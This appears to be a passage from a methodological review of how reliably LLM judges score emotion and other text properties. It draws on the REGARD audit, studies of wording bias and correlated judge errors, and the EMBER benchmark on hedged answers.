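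*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) addressed mismatched texts by expanding the collection to 192 vignettes, each with its own neutral counterpart. In one pair, a father looks through the papers for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, the balance is zero and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the brother co-signed the account and the money has grown by four percent. The characters, objects and length are almost the same.

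Even these pairs differ in vocabulary. VADER, a program that scores sentiment from a word list, scored the emotional vignettes about three times as high for negative language as their counterparts, because they contain words such as "died". None of the strongly positive or negative words it recognized names an emotion, but a probe could still use them. These words are unlikely to fully explain the probes' results, since Keeman's test statistics imply that VADER separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 0.69. A word-counting program trained on these texts, as the probes were, might do better.

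The larger collection also shows how badly a program can do at naming emotions when the text has no keywords. On average, a small classifier trained on Reddit comments gave the emotional vignettes a 44% chance of being emotional and their neutral counterparts 24%. But it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the vignettes, compared with 82.5% of texts with emotion words. Random guessing among its seven labels would get 14.3% right. The classifier did worse presumably because it often answered "neutral" and gave most of the remaining probability to disgust, whatever the emotion was. An LLM judge is far more capable, so its accuracy is unlikely to drop as much.

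Together, Keeman's results rule out the strong form of the wording view for these models. They are less informative about REGARD's three errors, which involve words like "crisis" and "fundamental" and courteous phrases. None of these name emotions, so leaving emotion words out of the vignettes doesn't control for them. A model that recognizes grief without the word "grief" might still score a dry biography as intense because it contains "revolutionary".

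### From an internal signal to a score

A probe can find information that the model's own answer barely uses. Researchers train the probe to pick out one signal and ignore everything else, while the model combines many signals to choose its next token. Take the invented deputy mayor who dismissed the council "with the town in deep crisis". Suppose a judge has one internal signal for whether the subject is in control and another for crisis wording, each either 0 or 1, and combines them like this:

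dominance score = 0.4 + 0.4 × control − 0.5 × crisis wording.

The plain version gets 0.8 and the version with the marker gets 0.3. A probe for control would find a 1 in both cases, so the judge has correctly represented who is in charge. The score still drops because the wording has its own path to the output. Real models are much more complicated, but the same thing can happen in them whenever a strong signal competes with a weaker one.

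Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, found competition between emotions in seven models from the Gemma and Llama families. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into more interpretable features, and switched features off one at a time to see which changed the model's answer. The disgust features were mostly weak and tended to be active alongside the stronger anger features, so the models often answered "anger" when the writer had reported disgust.

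The team then adjusted the strength of about 250 features per model, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The average F1 score for disgust, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.42 to 0.68. So the models had represented more about disgust than their answers showed. But when Shu and colleagues simply amplified the features for surprise, performance fell on nearly all the emotions, because the models began to choose surprise for texts where it was only faintly present.

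They also repeated the test after removing texts that contained words or phrases closely tied to one label. The unadjusted models' average F1 across the six emotions was 0.54 on the remaining texts, compared with 0.60 on the full set. The models' answers therefore held up fairly well without the most obvious words, which is useful evidence because it concerns the answers, not just the models' activations. However, the team also balanced the labels in the reduced set, which can change F1 by itself, so the 0.06 drop is only a rough measure of how much the words helped.

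The competition in these experiments was between two emotions. Crisis wording could mask evidence of control in the same way, but that would need its own test.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-4o mini, one of REGARD's judges, can infer more from a text than its immediate answers show. When Zheng and colleagues let it reason before answering, its accuracy on the nine combinations of surface and implied feeling rose from 32% to 43% on the same texts. Accuracy reached 46% when they had it identify the surface feeling first and the implied feeling second. But even with this prompt, the most helpful one, it got more than half of the texts wrong.

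## The view that the errors do not matter in the aggregate

An LLM judge that often misreads single texts may still be good enough for an audit. REGARD's conclusions are about whole models, and each model's average covers hundreds of answers. Defenders of LLM judges accept that any one score can be badly wrong, but argue that averages and rankings are still reliable. They also argue that judges handle context far better than word counting, the usual simple alternative.

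This view is correct for random errors, which averaging reduces. But when particular wording skews a judge's scores, averaging doesn't remove the error if some models use that wording more than others.

### What averaging removes

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from text to text, from systematic errors, which push scores in a consistent direction. Averaging reduces random errors. REGARD's two judges differed by 0.178 on arousal for a typical answer. If that difference were entirely random, their averages over 500 answers would typically differ by 0.178 ÷ √500, or about 0.008. Noise of that size could change the order only of models with nearly equal scores, such as Gemma-4-26B (0.574) and Ministral-14B (0.573).

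The two judges ranked the 19 models similarly on arousal, although their scores for single answers correlated at only 0.461. The Spearman correlation between their rankings was 0.93, which means that a model's rank typically differed by about two places from one judge to the other. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore treat the rank order as more reliable than the scores themselves. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, three judges also ranked 14 models almost identically (0.97–0.98), although even the two most similar judges disagreed on about one verdict in 18.

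Systematic errors can be harmless too. A judge that adds 0.1 to every arousal score still puts the models in the right order. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that a wrong verdict on two nearly equal texts has very little effect on the final ranking, so a pairwise judge can make many such mistakes and still rank well. They had six small models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated, showing each pair in both orders. Keeping the same verdict in both orders correlated strongly with ranking accuracy when the texts were very different (0.90), but much less when they were similar (0.25).

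This is somewhat reassuring about small errors, but REGARD reports large ones. The dominance score for the Tajik elections, for example, was 0.70 too low. By Brocai and Becker's reasoning, errors that large are the ones that damage a ranking.

*Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* also supports this view. It compared the average of twenty runs of each model with the average ratings of large groups of people. On a standard list of words, GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.90 for valence, 0.79 for arousal, and 0.89 to 0.93 for five basic emotions such as fear and disgust. Arousal had the weakest correlations overall, at 0.59 to 0.81 across models and datasets. These are good results, but the models rated only single words and images. A high arousal score for "catastrophe" is correct when the word is rated alone. The problem in REGARD supposedly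 starts when such a word appears in an otherwise calm text, which this study did not test.

### Judges compared with word counts

Language models do avoid some crude mistakes that word lists make. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) compared the two on 32,625 sentences from interviews with four commentators, including the investor Ray Dalio. The word list counted terms such as "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty, while a language model labelled each sentence emphatic, hedged or neutral. Dalio once said he could be relatively confident of some things, but "never absolutely totally confident". The word list scored this as highly certain, and the model labelled it hedged. The word list also counted the phrase "a certain body" as a sign of certainty.

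Of the 547 Dalio sentences that contained a certainty word, the model labelled 223 (41%) as hedged or neutral, so it evidently doesn't just score surface markers of certainty such as "absolutely". But nobody labelled the sentences by hand, and Chen's only check on the model was a second model. The 41% therefore measures how often the model and the word list disagreed, not the word list's error rate.

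Chen's main result is weaker than it looks. By word count, negative and emphatic language rose and fell together from month to month, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.93 for the four speakers. With the model's labels, the correlations were between −0.51 and 0.21. Chen concludes that counting words created a relationship that wasn't there, but the scoring formula may have created much of that relationship. It divides a month's total count of each kind of word by the average length of an interview instead of the total length of all the interviews. A month with five interviews therefore scores about five times as high as a month with one, on every kind of word. This would make any two kinds of word appear to rise and fall together, and negative words did correlate about as strongly with hedging words (0.80–0.88).

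In a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (2026), Chen scored each interview separately with a revised word list. Dalio's correlation fell from 0.85 to −0.28, so the individual sentences are better evidence for language models than the monthly correlations are.

The follow-up covers 256 interviews with 41 speakers. The share of negative sentences changed by only about six percentage points on average when Chen prepared the transcripts differently, as defenders of averages would predict. But in 49% of cases, the model and the word list gave correlations of opposite sign between negative and emphatic language. Most speakers had only four or five interviews, so many of these correlations are mostly noise. For the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who had 17, the two correlations still differed by 0.90. REGARD's central finding is a relationship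 between two scores, and a stable average doesn't guarantee that such a relationship is stable.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), three LLM judges rated 2,500 answers from 25 models, and 151 people rated 300 of them. One scale was responsiveness, roughly how well an answer adapts to the user and engages with the request. The judges' responsiveness ratings correlated at no more than 0.16 with an answer's length, formatting or exclamation marks. This is encouraging because exclamation marks are an obvious marker of enthusiasm. But Contreras didn't count importance markers or diplomatic phrasing, which are harder to detect automatically.

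On verbosity, the judges' average ratings of the models correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people. Most of this difference disappears after correcting for noise in the human averages, which had a reliability of only 0.31. The correction raises the human figure to about 0.79.

### A marker that changes the ranking

Errors cancel in a comparison only if they are unrelated to what is being compared. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states the condition formally for regressions that use model-generated labels: the errors must average zero for every combination of values of the variables under study. A comparison of two models requires only that the judge's average error be the same for both. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model that labels 95% of texts correctly can bias a comparison if its errors depend on the variable of interest.

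In a hypothetical case, models A and B write answers that people rate as equally intense, with an average arousal of 0.40. The judge's scores match people's ratings, except that they are 0.25 higher when an answer contains an importance marker. Model A uses these markers in 60% of its answers and model B in 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average arousal according to people | 0.400 | 0.400 |
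| Answers with an importance marker | 60% | 10% |
| Average amount the judge adds | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| Average arousal according to the judge | 0.550 | 0.425 |

Model A leads by 0.125 with no difference in content, even though 65% of the judge's scores are exactly right. In general,

false gap = excess marker effect × difference in how often the models use the marker.

The number of answers doesn't appear in this formula, so scoring 50,000 answers instead of 500 wouldn't change the gap but would make it look more certain.

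A judge can rank models in the wrong order even if it treats them all alike. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that consistent judging is enough to recover the right ranking when there are two possible scores, but not when there are three or more. Suppose a judge scores extreme texts correctly but gives every moderately intense text 0.9 instead of 0.5. A model whose answers should all score 0.5 then averages 0.9. A model whose answers should score 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest correctly averages 0.6, so it ranks below the first model when it should rank above it. Emotion scales have many possible scores, so this problem can affect them.

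The real gap in REGARD is about the same size as the invented one. Chetvergov and colleagues sorted the 19 models into evasive, moderate and expressive clusters. The four evasive models average 0.36 on arousal, and the seven expressive models average 0.53. After the team removed answers the judge had flagged as generic, a gap of 0.14 remained. They take this as a sign that the clusters differ in real emotional intensity. But some gap was inevitable because average arousal was one of the four measures they used to form the clusters.

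Importance markers probably can't explain the whole 0.14 gap. If each marker added 0.25, which matches the error on Lotfi Zadeh, the expressive models would have to use them in 56 percentage points more of their answers than the evasive models do. Even that estimate is generous, because with the corrected error of 0.16, the difference in use would have to be 88 points. The two answers about the Spitak earthquake also suggest that some models really write more intensely.

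Smaller differences are less reliable. If a marker raised the score by 0.05 and two models differed by 50 percentage points in how often they used it, the false gap would be 0.025. That is about the difference between two of the Russian models, GigaChat (0.508) and T-pro-it-2.1 (0.534). So the broad division between calm and intense models may well hold, but the order of models with similar scores could partly reflect their vocabulary.

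### Generic answers and low arousal

The strongest pattern in REGARD is that models with a larger share of generic answers, the templated replies a model gives when it avoids taking a stance, tend to have lower average arousal. The correlation across the 19 models is −0.81. YandexGPT is at one end, with 55% generic answers and an arousal of 0.34, and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 is at the other, with 1% and 0.58.

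The same judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, returned the warnings and scores together, so a single reading of an answer could determine both. If stock phrases lead the judge to flag an answer as generic and also to lower its arousal score, the flags and scores will correlate strongly across models. This correlation can't show whether the low scores are correct. They may be, since templated answers are usually calm, or the judge may score stock phrasing as calm regardless of what the answer conveys. That error would be the reverse of the one in which importance markers raise the score.

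Removing the flagged answers is a sensible check, and it narrowed the gap between the evasive and expressive clusters only from about 0.17 to 0.14, so those answers don't account for most of the difference. Generic answers also don't fully explain low arousal, because Qwen2.5-14B's arousal is almost as low as YandexGPT's (0.35) with fewer than half as many generic answers (22%). But the check doesn't remove stock phrasing in answers that weren't generic enough to be flagged. If the judge marks those down too, part of the remaining 0.14 comes from the same habit. Human ratings of how generic the answers are would help to settle this, because they wouldn't depend on the judge's impression.

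### Why agreement between judges proves little

Chetvergov and colleagues argue that because their judges come from different model families, a shared bias would have to come from something common in their training. This is a weak safeguard, since both models presumably learned from a lot of similar text.

Averaging also makes a shared mistake harder to notice. It removes the errors peculiar to single answers and leaves what the judges have in common, whether a correct view of the models or the same mistake. Either way, the judges would agree more closely on models than on single answers. *Magis-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of legal writing, reports near-perfect agreement among four judges on how to rank models (0.984 on a scale from 0 to 1) and suggests that they are responding to genuine differences in quality. They may be, but a shared mistake could also produce such agreement.

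Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o mini, decided how pairs of sentences relate logically, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective number of judges = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

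With φ at 0.391, nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, two judges would be equivalent to 1.44, so the second adds less than half of what an independent judge would. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors.

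Judges of different designs can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. From each of seven sets of graded ratings, they took the 12 errors a decision model was most confident about and checked what three ordinary LLM judges had answered.

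| Decision model | LLM verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

On all seven sets, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Combining their verdicts didn't reliably beat the best single judge.

This doesn't prove that the judges all tend to score wording. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases those people disagreed about, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the rubric. If so, any judge that kept to the written text would make errors in the same places. Either way, the judges' agreement with each other was a poor guide to whether people would agree with them.

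Contreras found that models that described themselves as responsive also got higher responsiveness ratings from the LLM judges (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation with people's ratings was only 0.18. This hints that language models share something with each other that they don't share with people, which comparing the judges only with each other would not have revealed. With only 25 models and a *p*-value of 0.04, however, the difference may be due to chance.

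The best test of a ranking is to compare it with a human one. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of models is in the same order. Before running the judges, they decided that a median above 0.8 would indicate a stable ranking. The median was 0.67, which for nine models means that six of the 36 pairs were in the wrong order.

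The two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached 0.89 even though their choices often differed from individual votes, so such errors do not always matter in the aggregate. But GPT-6 Luna, the model OpenAI recommends as a replacement for GPT-4o mini, reached only 0.17, perhaps because it ran with reasoning turned off. Its errors also depended on which models were being compared. It scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than the voters did, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even agreement between the two best judges did not guarantee a correct result, since each matched the voters' preference on 22 of 23 pairs of models and both got the same pair wrong.

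These were judgments of quality, and emotion rankings might hold up better or worse. Chetvergov and colleagues don't report how people would rank their models, but their existing human ratings may be enough for a rougher check. If the 300 answers that people rated are spread evenly over the models, about 63 come from the evasive cluster and 111 from the expressive one. Even if the human arousal ratings had a fairly wide standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on the difference between the clusters would be about 0.06, which is small enough to show whether people also see a gap of 0.14.

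## The view that the raters and the rubric are at fault

Every error described so far is a gap between a model's score and the average human rating, so blaming the model assumes that the human average is right. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) call this assumption crucial to their work but acknowledge that it can fail, because annotators can be biased, be careless or lack context.

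Defenders of the judges can also argue that people disagree about arousal and dominance even when they are careful. The definitions of the scales are loose, so raters and judges may be answering different questions. Wording is also part of a text's tone, and a judge of tone is supposed to take it into account. A judge's score could therefore be far from the human mean even if the judge followed its instructions. This defence works well for the REGARD case about the Tajik elections, where the rubric leaves the target's meaning open, but less well for the other two.

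### The three cases against the rubric

The rubric that Chetvergov and colleagues gave their judges describes an arousal of 0.5 as "noticeable but moderate emotional charge". That description doesn't specify whether any visible enthusiasm counts as emotional charge or only a feeling that readers pick up. The answer about Lotfi Zadeh credits him with an "enormous contribution" and "new horizons". If any visible enthusiasm counts, the judge score of 0.50 is exactly right. If readers have to pick up the feeling, the raters' 0.25 is better, because stock praise conveys little of it. Chetvergov and colleagues evidently prefer the second reading, since they fault the judges for missing the "experiential force" of the content.

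The ends of the valence scale are labelled "strongly negative" and "strongly positive", which could describe a mood, but also "condemning" and "admiring", which describe an attitude. An answer could be warm toward Kazakhstan's Uzbeks while describing hardships they face. Raters who scored the group's situation would give that answer a low score, while a judge that scored the attitude would give it a high one.

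According to Chetvergov and colleagues, the raters saw ambivalence in the answer. Their mean score was close to 0.5, the rubric's value for "clearly mixed" portrayals. If readers had to infer the reservations from tactful phrasing, the portrayal was arguably not *clearly* mixed, and a score of 0.6 or 0.7 would be defensible. But 0.90 is close to the description "admiring", and an answer can be courteous without being admiring. The loose rubric explains only part of the gap unless the answer was in fact warm.

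The rubric scores dominance from 0, for a target that is "passive, constrained, or powerless", to 1, for one that is forceful or able to shape outcomes. Chetvergov and colleagues describe the event behind the 1992 Tajik elections as a forcible seizure of power. The raters' 0.80 fits the people who seized power. But the target was the elections, and an election that armed groups override is highly constrained, which fits the judge's 0.10. The rubric has no rule for choosing between these two readings.

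This problem extends beyond one answer. Of the 500 targets, 180 are events or cultural objects and places, including monuments, epics and traditional cuisines. It is hard to say what would make a traditional dish powerless. Careful raters could easily interpret "powerless" differently, which may be one reason they agreed least on dominance. One test would be to calculate agreement separately for persons and organisations, which can act. If alpha were much higher for them, the scale would be more at fault than the raters.

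### Rules for diplomatic language

Researchers who study diplomacy have to decide what courteous language means, because so much of their material is courteous. Yoel and Revolinsky (2026), in *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset*, collected 17,700 public remarks by US Secretaries of State. They had a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, code the stance of sentences towards the government of a named country as favourable (+1), neutral (0) or unfavourable (−1). Several of the ten rules in their prompt concern the kinds of wording at issue in REGARD.

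| Kind of sentence | Example | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremonial goodwill, even if formulaic | Congratulating the people of Ghana on their national day | +1 |
| Polite demand | Urging Egypt's government to release journalists | −1 |
| Contact without praise | Talking to Russia about arms control | 0 |
| Support for a people against their government | Standing with Iranians who call for freedom | −1 |
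| Crisis in a country | Reporting a war or famine | −1 only if the sentence blames or pressures the government |
| Mixed message | Differences with China, but cooperation on climate | The stance that the sentence stresses or ends on, or 0 if balanced |

Under these rules, a courteous statement can be coded as favourable or unfavourable. Congratulations count as favourable because Yoel and Revolinsky regard even routine ones as a deliberate signal of goodwill. A polite demand counts as unfavourable because the courtesy doesn't change what the speaker wants. If REGARD had used similar rules, the score for the Uzbek answer would have depended on whether its courtesy was the message or only softened a criticism.

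The codebook also separates the target from other parties in the same sentence. A sentence that condemns Russia's invasion of Ukraine is unfavourable to Russia but not to Ukraine. A similar rule for dominance could require judges and raters to score the elections rather than the people who took power.

An explicit rule makes scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't make them right for every purpose. Someone auditing a chatbot for hidden reservations about a minority wouldn't want formulaic courtesy to count as warmth. Yoel and Revolinsky's validation also doesn't show that the model applied the rules correctly. Their stance scores correlated at 0.82 with how closely countries' votes at the United Nations matched those of the United States. Such a correlation depends mostly on large differences between countries, such as the one between Iran and Japan, and could be high even if the model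 misread many polite sentences.

### Rubrics that name the markers

In some studies, a judge that responds to surface markers is following its prompt. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 language-model agents, each of which relayed the important parts to the next. To test whether emotion survived, they had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score emotional intensity from 1 to 7. Their description of a 7 includes "hyperbolic, all-caps, exclamations", so a judge that ignored capital letters would be misapplying the scale.

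The texts were five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle. The calmest is written in flat sentences. The most intense has phrases in capitals and a row of exclamation marks, and its writer reports a racing heart and a morning of happy tears. The judge's average scores rose from 1.80 for the calmest to 5.95 for the most intense. Because the capitals and exclamation marks increase along with the reported feelings, these scores can't show which of them the judge relied on.

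The definition also affects the study's conclusion. After 100 relays, the average score of the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, which Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret as a muting of emotion. A relay could lower the score just by changing capitals to lowercase, even if it kept the tears and the racing heart. But people who read relayed texts also found them less emotionally resonant, so the scale alone doesn't explain the muting.

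Naming the markers didn't make the judge consistent, either. When it scored the most intense post alone 20 times, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.11, roughly what sixteen scores of 7 and four of 1 or 2 would produce. When the judge received all five posts together, the standard deviation fell to 0.22. A judge can therefore apply clear instructions unreliably.

This defence is weaker for REGARD's judges, because the midpoint of their arousal scale refers to emotional charge, not wording. The judges had to decide for themselves whether importance words were evidence of that charge.

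### How much definitions matter

Researchers had evidence that loose definitions cause errors well before REGARD. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, pointed out that "sentiment" can mean either an emotion or an opinion. For example, a tweet can express both grief about an attack on a politician and support for that politician. Burnham gave three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B) three different prompts for labelling tweets. One asked for the emotional valence, one for the stance towards a target, and one just for the "sentiment".

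On 2,390 tweets that people had labelled for support or opposition, the stance prompt did best with all three models, by a wide margin with the two larger ones. The valence prompt did worst, and the sentiment prompt fell in between. On 2,000 tweets that people had labelled for valence, the valence prompt beat the sentiment prompt slightly but consistently. The models mostly treated "sentiment" as valence. A researcher who used the sentiment prompt to measure opinions would have seen many errors and might have blamed the models for attending to tone, when the fault was in the prompt's wording. REGARD's valence scale mixes mood and attitude, so it could cause the same confusion.

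Licht and colleagues asked language models to rate how much fear, anxiety or worry Americans expressed about immigration, and told them not to count dislike, resentment or blame. The team then selected 60 pairs of texts that scores from one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and scores derived from human comparisons had put in opposite orders. Four annotators judged each pair without knowing which method had produced which order.

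| Order that the new annotators supported | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The model's | 41 |
| The original human one | 1 |
| Neither | 18 |

In one conflicting pair, the first respondent was afraid of who might be crossing unsecured borders. The second wanted to get "the upper hand" on immigration and keep English as the main language, and used three exclamation marks. The original human raters scored the second text higher on fear, while the model scored the first higher. If fear is defined to exclude resentment, the model's order looks right. In this case, the human raters seem to have been influenced by the heated tone. The model may still have taken a shortcut, since the word "afraid" alone would have been enough to produce that order.

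The 41-to-1 result is striking because the original human scores drew on about 38 comparisons per text, while REGARD has three ratings per answer. But two of the four annotators were study authors, and the four agreed only modestly (an alpha of 0.41). The team also sampled the most extreme conflicts, where human scores that are off by chance are especially common. The result therefore shows that a large gap can come mostly from errors in the human scores, but not that the model is usually better than people.

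A less extreme comparison leads to a similar conclusion. Experts' direct ratings of the negativity of political advertisements had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores from crowdworkers' comparisons. Qwen-2.5-72B's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the experts' ratings and 0.91 with the crowdworkers' scores. Better instructions have limits, though, since adding anchors for points on the scale didn't consistently improve on giving the models five random examples.

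Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, partly blame the annotation guidelines for low agreement between annotators. Linguistics students labelled sentences from TED talks as expressing an emotion ("affect"), an evaluation of a person ("judgement") or an evaluation of a thing ("appreciation"). The guidelines didn't say whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. In "Despite everything, she stood tall and smiled", the smile is explicit affect and the resilience is an implied judgement, so students could reasonably choose either label or both. The students' alphas for the three categories were only 0.19 to 0.23.

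Three language models agreed with a senior linguist more closely than the students did, at 0.23 to 0.47 compared with 0.16 to 0.25. This comparison exaggerates the models' advantage, because the students' figures measure agreement among three people at once, the linguist included, and the students' disagreements with each other pull them down. The prompt also mattered a great deal. On one model, three prompts for the same task gave F1 scores of 0.24, 0.43 and 0.49. The prompts differed in several ways, including the length of the definitions and the kind of examples, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible.

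*Beyond Text*, a study of dialogue, seems to give the most direct support for blaming the human ratings, because it attributes its models' weaker results on arousal and dominance to noisy annotations. But it also cites an earlier system that used the sound of the same recordings and scored 0.74 on arousal and 0.60 on dominance, while the best language models reached only 0.48 and 0.44. Even if the two studies divided the data differently, the score of 0.74 makes it unlikely that noisy ratings limit arousal scores to about 0.48. The language models received only short verbal descriptions of volume, pitch and speed, and *Beyond Text* suggests that this loss of sound may have lowered their arousal and dominance scores. Disagreement among raters may therefore not be the main cause of the low scores.

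### What disagreement cannot explain

Disagreement among raters makes a human mean uncertain. If individual ratings on each REGARD scale have a standard deviation of 0.25, we can use the alphas to estimate how much of that variation comes from raters disagreeing about the same answer, and therefore how far a mean of three ratings could be from the mean of a very large panel.

| Target | Judge score | Human mean | Approximate 95% range for a large panel's mean |
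|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi Zadeh (arousal) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01–0.49 |
| Uzbeks in Kazakhstan (valence) | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.24–0.62 |
| 1992 elections in Tajikistan (dominance) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.55–1.00 |

The judge's score for Zadeh is at the edge of the range. Since Chetvergov and colleagues chose the cases for their large gaps, the true ranges should be somewhat wider, and rater noise could plausibly explain this score. The other two scores are too far outside their ranges for rater noise to explain. If the human ratings are wrong there, the raters must have answered a different question.

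Random disagreement also can't produce errors that consistently accompany particular words, because it averages out over many answers. Suppose half of REGARD's 300 rated answers contain importance markers. Given the judges' average error on arousal, chance would rarely make the average judge–human gap differ by more than about 0.03 between the two halves. If the judges' scores exceeded people's by 0.10 more on the answers with markers than on the rest, noisy ratings wouldn't explain the difference.

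Some mismatches persist even where people agree. Inoshita and colleagues' models often gave a different label from the human one on Reddit comments that every annotator had labelled the same way. The models that Imamovic and colleagues tested made a consistent mistake, labelling many evaluations as emotions. They identified 84–90% of the sentences that the senior linguist had labelled affect, but only 16–22% of those labelled judgement. In that scheme, calling someone's work an enormous contribution is an evaluation, not an emotion. A judge with the same tendency would score Zadeh's answer too high on arousal, so this is some evidence for REGARD's explanation, although it rests on one linguist's labels.

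Unlike noise, a difference in definitions could produce errors that depend on wording. If people discount stock praise when they rate arousal and judges count it, their scores will differ wherever stock praise appears. Finding that errors cluster around importance markers would therefore rule out carelessness by the raters as the explanation, but it wouldn't show that the judges had misread anything.

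Researchers could test whether a judge misread the text or only used a different definition by adding the missing rule to the rubric and having both people and judges score the answers again. For arousal, the rule might be that conventional praise doesn't count as emotional charge. The judge's score for Zadeh's answer should then fall close to the human score if the judge had only been using a broader definition, but stay too high if it reacts to the words regardless of the rule. Researchers could also try the opposite rule, that praise does count. If the raters' scores then rose to the judge's, that would also suggest that the original dispute was about definitions.

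The simplest test for the Tajik answer is to replace the single dominance question with two, one about the elections and one about the people who took power. If the judge scored the elections at 0.10 and the people who took power at 0.90, it would have interpreted the text correctly, and the rubric would have caused the original gap. If it scored both low, the crisis framing would be a much more likely cause.

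## What happens when only the wording changes

If a judge scores wording instead of content, its score should change when someone edits only the wording. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses this idea to define scoring bias. When an edit preserves a text's facts and logic, an unbiased judge gives both versions the same score on average, so the marker effect is zero.

Few edits meet that condition perfectly. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I'm not sure, but the bridge opened in 1932" report the same fact, but the second writer expresses less confidence in it. A change in the score is therefore easier to interpret alongside a baseline, such as how people react to the same edit, or how often the judge gives different answers for identical text. Experiments since 2024 leave little doubt that wording alone can change a judge's answers, but the size of the effect varies enormously, and none of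 the main experiments scored emotion.

### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, an early benchmark for this question. EMBER uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot gave to factual questions, and that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added either a confident phrase, such as "I am confident that", or a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", drawn from the 20 confident phrases and 20 hedges that language models use most often. Human annotators made sure that the results read naturally. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was correct.

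The table shows how often each judge accepted the 844 correct answers from GPT-4.

| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

When correct answers contained a hedge, Llama-3-8B rejected about half of them, while the larger model from the same family lost only 3 percentage points. Size doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o lost 19 points and the older GPT-4 Turbo gained 2. Confident phrases didn't improve any judge's results, and they lowered two judges' results by nearly 5 points.

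The judges were more accurate on incorrect answers when those answers were hedged. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 87.2%, but only because it became more likely to reject any hedged answer. Accuracy on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers therefore understates the bias, because the gain on incorrect answers partly offsets the loss on correct ones.

To count every change, the team defined the verdict switch rate:

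verdict switch rate = % of verdicts that go from right to wrong + % that go from wrong to right.

For Llama-3-8B and hedged correct answers, the switch rate is 47.3 + 0.1 = 47.4%. Nearly all the changes go the same way, which is what a systematic bias produces. In a second part of the benchmark, judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair. When both answers contained hedges, Llama-3-8B's switch rate was 22.1%, but its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, so the changes had no consistent direction. The switch rate can detect this instability, which accuracy misses. But it also counts verdicts that would have changed on a second run anyway, so it needs a baseline from repeated runs on unedited texts.

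EMBER, unusually, includes a human comparison. Nine people, three for each version, judged 100 of the answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% with no added phrase, 87.3% with confident phrases and 87.0% with hedges. These figures combine correct and incorrect answers, so people could have some bias that doesn't show in them. But GPT-4o's accuracy on the same kind of mixture, calculated from its results on GPT-4's answers, falls from about 91% to 76%. A bias that large would have been obvious in people too, so most of the markers' effect on GPT-4o is beyond what people show. The human sample is too small to rule out a bias like Llama-3-70B's, which lowers its accuracy on the mixture by only about one point.

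Some hedges are also stronger than others. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor. A judge might reasonably treat that opening as declining to answer, although the human results suggest that people mostly didn't.

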